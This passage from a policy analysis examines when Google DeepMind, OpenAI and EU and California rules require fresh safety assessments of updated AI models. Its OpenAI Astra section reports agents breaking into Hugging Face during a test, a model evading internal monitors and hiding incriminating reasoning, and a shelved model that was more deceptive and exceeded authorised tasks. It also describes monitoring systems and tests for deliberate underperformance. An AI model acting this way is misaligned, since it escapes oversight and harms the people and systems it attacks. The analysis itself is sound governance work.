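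This only works if every material gain leads to a full assessment. Google can decide that a gain doesn't undermine its earlier reasons, and capability can then rise by more than m without a full assessment. In that case the lighter tests are the main protection, and Google says only that it may run them.

The framework also gives no number for "material". In the example, a threshold of 4 points leads to three new full assessments, a threshold of 10 leads to one, after the fourth update, and a threshold of 20 leads to none. Google could use any of these thresholds and still follow the written rule.

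General scores are imprecise and may miss a gain in one dangerous skill, which are good reasons to avoid a fixed number. Google could still publish a provisional figure and let its staff order an assessment when an update falls below it. Outsiders would then have a figure to check Google's decisions against, as they did with Anthropic's fourfold rule.

The framework does not currently identify who decides whether an update needs a new assessment. The GovAI post points out that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the lack of detail about when outside experts take part.

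### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025. It called the model its most capable yet but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw the missing report as a breach of promises Google made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google said that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card "meager" and the situation worrisome, Fortune reported. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

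The label was a poor guide to how much the model had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out less than two months after Gemini 2.0 Pro and scored 9 ECI points higher, one of the largest gains in the earlier comparison. Gemini 2.0 Pro is not listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* because, according to a note there, Google released it only as an experimental model. The previous Pro model with a card was therefore Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose last version scored 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

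The dispute was mainly about publication. The missing model card left outsiders unable to check whether Google had tested the model, but it does not show that Google failed to do so. Version 3.1 of the framework, which came a year later, would have required a full assessment before release, because it does not exempt models labelled experimental. But it does not require Google to publish the results of each assessment. Google aims to inform governments only if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

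Google also told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then not publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. His concern applies to ordinary updates too. Google released two more versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in May and June, and the model card is now dated 27 June.

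Other companies were also publishing less that spring. Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 similarly brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### One long report for Gemini 3

Google's later practice fits the promise of one report per model family. The company published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025. In July 2026, this was still the only full report listed on Google DeepMind's safety page, although the company had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February, and several models in its faster and cheaper Flash line.

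The updates' model cards relied partly on earlier ones. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies. It reports the results of automated safety tests as changes from Gemini 3 Pro and describes them as consistent with that model's original assessment. These tests cover matters such as the content and tone of answers and unjustified refusals, so they don't show how Google assessed the model against its critical capability levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 1.6 points on the ECI, which would not count as material in the example of the six updates.

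The Flash models form a longer chain. Google dated the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash 19 May 2026 and had published cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 by 2 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for known limitations and acceptable use. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers them to the 3.7 card, and its entry on acceptable use contains the older model's name.

Reusing text that still applies is harmless, but for dangerous capabilities, readers need to know which version last had a full assessment and how much capability has risen since. A reference to the previous card does not provide this information. The framework is also less strict about models behind Google's frontier, since Google may apply change assessments to them but doesn't commit to doing so.

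### The Gemini 4 releases

Gemini 4 Argon clearly received a full assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, assesses the model against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, as well as the new tracked levels. Outside testers took part in the assessments for all three areas of misuse. For weapons, Google also examined whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

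Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). The model card is dated 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety.

An early release of this kind may not need a full assessment first, because the framework exempts low-risk external deployments, which it defines as small, private releases to particular outside groups. Google's governance staff must judge the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a threshold. If the model has reached a critical level, they also need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control.

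The exemption is reasonable because it relies on restricted access and does not assume that the model is harmless. Outside experts can also find problems before the public gets the model. However, Google sets no maximum number of users or length of time, which is a weakness. Argon's first release seems to fit the definition, but Riley does not report that Google used the exemption, and the company may have finished the full assessment beforehand.

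The evidence for Carbon is less complete. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model. Google first gave it to some cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and took part in the US government's voluntary testing before wider release. In early November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included Argon but not Carbon. Google made Carbon generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and may have published a card then.

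If Carbon came from a new foundational training run, Google had to assess it fully before general release. If it was a version of Argon, Google had to decide whether the gain was material and could undermine the case it had made for Argon. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, and TrustList reports that it doubled Argon's success rate on Google's internal test of writing secure code. Even a gain this large would not automatically require a full assessment. If Google had already assumed that Argon could be dangerous in cyberattacks and added safeguards to match, it might have argued that the same safeguards were enough for Carbon.

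The choice of baseline matters in Neon's case. Neon came out eight days after Carbon's general release and was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis scored it only one point above Carbon. If the two models share a training run and Google had assessed Carbon fully, Neon probably needed no more than the lighter check. If Argon was the last version with a full assessment, Google had to compare Neon with Argon, and the gain was about ten points.

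The release dates and scores don't show which of these routes Google took for Carbon or Neon. Google could clarify this in a model card by naming the last fully assessed checkpoint and explaining why it did or did not consider the gain since then material.

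## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold reached before release

Google DeepMind decides whether to reassess an update by comparing it with the last version it fully assessed, while OpenAI asks whether a new or changed system could plausibly reach a capability threshold. In August 2026 this approach led OpenAI to warn about its Astra model almost four weeks before releasing it.

### Which systems the framework covers

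OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the risk in a Safeguards Report, its internal record of the protections around a model. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
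- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the change makes the earlier reports out of date
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

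OpenAI can also choose a checkpoint to assess during training if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. In unclear cases, its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

The general rule works well for a series of small updates because it depends on how close a system is to a threshold, not on how much the system has changed since the last version. A developer can't reset the count by publishing another analysis, as it can under Anthropic's current rule for public models. The weakness is that "plausible chance" isn't quantified, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how carefully OpenAI tracks each system's distance from the threshold.

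Taken literally, the example of incremental updates leaves out updates that OpenAI expected to bring a large gain, although the general rule would still cover them. OpenAI can't discover an unexpected gain without testing for one, so it needs tests that are practical to run on every update.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so its evaluations had to scale as well. The company therefore runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, check whether the automated tests are measuring the right things. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive, but the framework does not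 require one for each model.

If OpenAI has found a model to be below its High threshold, a footnote ordinarily exempts fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions from extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible for most fine-tunes, but a derived model can gain as much as DeepSeek's R1 did over V3, so the exemption is only safe if someone runs the automated tests anyway.

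### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI did not count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model and released it without a system card in April 2025, the same month as the new framework. In the framework's announcement, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed six releases for which it had already done so. The list omits GPT-4.1 but includes Operator and deep research, which are products built around a model.

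Neither the announcement nor the framework's section on scope defines "frontier", so OpenAI could exclude GPT-4.1 without breaking its promise. A model weaker than the company's best may well need less scrutiny, but without a system card, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 did.

On 5 February 2026, Sam Altman announced that GPT-5.3-Codex, a point release specialised in coding, was the first OpenAI model to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. A month later, OpenAI extended its cyber safeguards to the general-purpose GPT-5.4, as AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reported.

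The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's new AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods.

The text partly supports both sides. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. But its accompanying description of the danger mentions a model that combines hacking ability with long-range autonomy and could get around the company's own monitoring. The requirement as written favours the Midas Project. Because it covers internal use, it could also take effect before any release.

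OpenAI had given its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a product with no generation number, and its first in cybersecurity to a specialised point release. Anyone watching only for flagship launches would have missed both.

### From the first warning to the release

A model reaches the next level in cybersecurity, Critical, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

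On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training.

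When the framework came out in 2025, Mowshowitz worried in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the High threshold for cybersecurity might be too high and that models might move quickly from High to Critical. Astra bore out the second worry six months after the first High rating.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller training runs, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. The disclosure followed a July security test in which OpenAI's agents, not including Astra, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

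The company also described its new monitoring, in which detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

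**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the material was in Astra's training data, so it also tested the model on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer's software from inside a hardened browser, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system.

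On 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning, OpenAI released the model and named it GPT-6 Astra. The company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

It is unclear how far the Critical finding caused the two-week pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but its post of 1 September describes the pause as following that incident. None of the company's three posts gives the pause's start and end dates. The break-in may have set off the pause before anyone had concluded that Astra might be Critical, in which case the threshold slowed the training only later.

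### What the framework prescribed

The table compares the April 2025 text with OpenAI's own account of what it did.

| Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's account, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August |
| At Critical, halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | It paused some training for two weeks, the largest run for longer, and Astra work that fell short of the new controls; other work continued |
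| Protect Critical models during development, whatever the release plans | It isolated workloads, encrypted checkpoints and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before deployment | It concluded on 1 September that its safeguards did so |

According to Fortune, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI slowed development but does not report a complete halt, even for Astra.

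The wording offers a defence of this. The halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule this out. By the time it confirmed the level, it considered its safeguards sufficient. The halt also lasts only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI went further by keeping many workloads paused until they met the new controls.

But if only a confirmed finding counts, a company can avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it finishes its tests. Astra already had its abilities in early August, before OpenAI was sure of them. The framework also says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical should be treated with extreme caution. The three posts list many safeguards but give no general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. OpenAI took burdensome precautions that went well beyond its earlier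 practice, but it did not do what a plain reading of its own rule required.

Critics had expected something like this. In 2025 a post on AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the old one and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also called the framework "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that safeguards worked or yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI planned to keep releasing models past both thresholds and rely on safeguards, whereas the first version barred the company from training a Critical model further while the risk remained.

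Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) made a similar point about the industry, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted the word "pacing" but neither was stopping.

OpenAI's evidence for going ahead with the release is mixed. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also modelled tests on the July incident, giving each model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

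The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards that justified continuing, and it was less dependable for Astra, the model that most needed it.

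### GPT-6.1 and other changes to Astra

OpenAI soon had to decide how to handle changed versions. It covered two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September. A week later it added another appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Dots are a new deployment of an existing model, which the framework covers if the change makes earlier reports out of date. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a specialised security model on 5 November, links to a separate card.

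It is easier to tell which assessment an update relies on from the appendices and dated change log than from Google's chain of references between model cards. But the appendices and log don't make clear how much new testing each update received.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

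OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a rule based only on gains in those abilities could have allowed the release. OpenAI had learned from the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 that it needed to be able to block a release for other reasons.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the sequence of public names, the only trace of the model it shelved is a missing number.

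### The UK's hardest network test

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks. The institute had reviewed the network's security design and had not deliberately left a way in, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model had to find its own route and exploit it without human help.

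GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test infrastructure stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users of either Astra model would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, during which a real company might have noticed an intruder. But that run cost only about $50 in compute, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

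The results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical, because the test closely resembles the second definition. They are weaker evidence of a sudden jump in underlying skill. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole attack, so steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden rise in the success rate.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the easier range. AISI reported in April that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results show intermediate stages on the way to Astra that a much harder test could not detect.

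A rough calculation shows how small a change could explain the new results. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 76%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. When an attack has many independent steps and any error ruins it, raising the success rate from 22% to 76% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 5.5, regardless of the number of steps.

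That improvement is finite but fast. On METR's scale, it would mean tasks 5.5 times as long, or about two and a half doublings. At the pace METR measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that many doublings took about a year, but Sol and Astra were released less than two months apart. Real attacks allow retries, so the 5.5 figure is only illustrative.

Tests with graded difficulty also found a large gain, without a leap from nothing to everything. The security company Irregular gave both models tasks on real software and hardware, along with simulated attacks, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

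| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Multiple of the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, which suggests the labels are only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model. But Sol could already do some of this work, and Astra still failed at much of it.

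Astra's gain on the general index, the ECI, was much smaller, at 4 points. A safety rule triggered by a 5-point gain would therefore not have applied to the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra gained further on the index, but Zero Energy could not show any improvement because GPT-6 Astra had already solved it every time.

### Models in use before release

If OpenAI had assessed Astra only when it was ready for sale, it would have discovered the danger after training and testing the model under weaker controls. OpenAI was able to find it earlier because the framework also covers internal agents and checkpoints during development. But the general requirement to run the automated tests applies before deployment, and OpenAI assesses an earlier checkpoint only if its forecasts give it a reason to.

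Some models are never released. Besides GPT-5.6 Sol, another model played a key role in the July break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named this model, and had since deactivated it. A trigger tied to release would never have applied to it. The break-in also happened during an evaluation, so a developer needs secure controls before it measures a dangerous ability.

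Monitoring had similar gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored all training and inference that used tools. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, who found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the test began.

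Internal use also increases the safety buffer a company needs. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and uses each one internally for three months first. If capabilities grow by 14 ECI points a year and the developer takes a month to respond, it needs a buffer of about 5 points if it assesses models when internal use begins. If it waits until release, its strongest internal model can be six months ahead of the last one it assessed, and it needs a buffer of about 8 points. Public benchmark records would be 3 or 4 points behind the company's strongest internal model.

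OpenAI has since added checks that do not depend on a release. A new Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it as a coding agent, and then goes through a period of restricted use. Anthropic similarly carried out a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely. During training, a model may act with tools before anyone has approved it for internal use. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the model is ever named.

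Outsiders still depend heavily on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. The company promises to publish its findings for major deployments, but that promise does not cover a model that it shelves or keeps for itself. It announced the Astra warning early because it thought the public and security researchers should know. Customers first got access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large training run for its successors had resumed.

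## How EU and US rules separate a new model from a modified one

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each decide, under their own policies, whether a system has changed enough to need new tests. A law has to set a common standard for several companies. The European Union treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as a single model, and has a separate rule for outsiders who modify it. California requires a report on any "substantially modified" version but lets the larger companies decide what that means.

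### One training run, one model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

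The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make versions hard to tell apart. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

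Google DeepMind's procedure for updates uses nearly the same definition. Under that definition too, DeepSeek's R1 is a version of V3, despite its new name.

A provider's duties continue when a new version counts as the same model. The European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Placing a model on the market is the most obvious occasion for a full assessment, but this means *first* making it available in the EU, so releasing a later version of the same model doesn't count. How well the EU handles updates therefore depends on its rules for reassessing models already on the market.

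The broad definition of the life cycle also makes some duties apply earlier. Providers should estimate their training compute before the large run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10^25 operations. If the estimate is lower, they should keep counting, because later training adds to the total.

The EU rules are less clear for models used only inside the company that developed them. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that only helps to design its successor might be exempt. But if it came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, it is arguably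 a version of that model, and the continuing duties would cover it. The unnamed OpenAI model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could be exempt or covered, depending on which pre-training run produced it.

### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that this threshold applies only to these downstream companies, so the original provider can exceed it and still have the same model.

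For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is at about 3.3 × 10^24. The kinds of fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 would all fall below it:

| Modification | Share of original compute | Operations | Factor below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools, as Toolformer did | 0.1% | 10^22 | 333 |
| Upper end of typical fine-tuning | 1% | 10^23 | 33 |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 13 |
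| Training on cleaned scientific text | 10% | 10^24 | 3.3 |

Toolformer's gain on some tasks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. A modifier could therefore in principle take a model trained with 10^25 operations, use a thousandth of that compute, and get a model that performs those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The rule measures only the compute used for the modification, not the resulting gain in capability. Newer models may gain less from tool training, but removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, also takes little compute and can matter.

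The European Commission gives two main reasons for the rule. A modification that uses a fixed amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. And the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, so it is fair to give the modifier duties too. This reasoning implies that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications in its own assessment, as OpenAI tried to do before it published the weights of gpt-oss.

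The Commission's descriptions of the test are in some tension. The guidelines treat the one-third compute figure as a sign of a significant change, so a fine-tune below that figure could still make its author a provider if it made the model much more dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. A small company would probably rely on the FAQ. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

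Modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets a fixed threshold instead, at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that keeps its training compute secret therefore exposes its customers to a stricter rule. For example, if the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knew this could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 before crossing the threshold, while one who couldn't find out or estimate the figure would cross it at 3.3 × 10^24, a fiftieth as much.

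A modifier who exceeds the threshold normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risk.

The criterion also refers to one modification at a time. If three companies in turn each add 20% of the original compute, none of them passes a third, although together they have added 60%. In its passage on modifiers, the Commission doesn't explain whether to add such contributions together.

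### Updates under the EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. The code combines light, frequent checks with a full assessment at certain moments.

The light checks can be automated tests. Each company decides when in the model's life cycle to run them and justifies the choice in its safety framework. It can base these trigger points on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or what tools the model can use. For example, a company could test after every doubling of training compute and again before giving the model a web browser. If the results look worrying, it has to widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

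The company must do a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the process applies before a new release or a significant update.

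The same condition requires the company to update its model report, the document in which it explains its assessment to the EU's AI Office. Samwald and colleagues list several examples:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or available tools change materially, for instance through more post-training or a larger inference budget.
- People start to use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
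- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

If the company itself makes the change and plans to release it, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report first. R1 would probably have come under this rule even though it was legally the same model as V3. A much better scaffold around unchanged weights could also come under it, although Google DeepMind's check after post-training would miss that change. The examples include tendencies as well as capabilities, so a change in behaviour like GPT-4o's in April 2025 could count, but only if it was relevant to one of the systemic risks the company had assessed.

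The Code also requires a company to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or it is similarly safe to a model already assessed.

This last idea, which Samwald and colleagues call "similarly safe or safer", reduces the work for a company's lesser models. The company compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed in full. For a given risk, the new model must raise no materially different scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no other known feature likely to increase the risk. The company can then skip the outside evaluation it would otherwise need for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that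 trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the developer has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little left to do for the other two if it protects them in similar ways.

That is a sensible use of testers' time, provided the benchmarks cover the relevant danger. A smaller model with special training in biology could score below the reference model on general tests but above it on tests of dangerous biological capabilities. The Code specifies relevant benchmarks, which should catch this case if the company picks them honestly.

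"Materially" has no numerical threshold, as in Google DeepMind's framework, and the company makes the first judgement. But here the AI Office receives the report and can question it.

### California's "substantially modified" version

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold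 alone.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by how much compute was used to train it, which is a firmer definition than the companies' own. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

The Act requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). The report covers basic matters such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers, defined by annual revenues above $500 million according to the National Law Review, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report.

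California's *SB 53* does not define "substantially modified". It instead requires each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. An outside group relied on such a framework in its complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Frontier developers with lower revenues must also publish reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide when a changed model needs a new report.

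A company that can choose the threshold for a substantial gain can also choose the baseline for measuring it. Suppose a company counted any gain above 5 ECI points as substantial. None of OpenAI's point releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified when compared with the release before it, since the largest single gain was 3.7 points. But GPT-5.4 would have qualified if compared with GPT-5, the last model with a report, because it scored 6.5 points higher. The Act would allow either method, as long as the company described its choice.

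It is also unclear whether a model becomes a "modified version" when it gets a new scaffold or a larger inference budget but its weights stay the same. Neither change would add to the compute count, which covers only training.

Those who fine-tune someone else's model appear to fall outside most of these rules. The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up that uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model stays below that threshold, however capable the resulting model is.

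SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Their frameworks must also cover internal risks, including a model getting around oversight, and developers must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The Act does not set a measure of extensive use or specify when a changed internal model needs a new assessment, so a quarterly summary could describe tests on a checkpoint that staff have since replaced. Still, the reporting duty can cover models that never go on sale, which the transparency reports and most public benchmarks cannot.

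The definitions may change. The National Law Review notes that the California Department of Technology must review them every year and may recommend updates.

### New York's version

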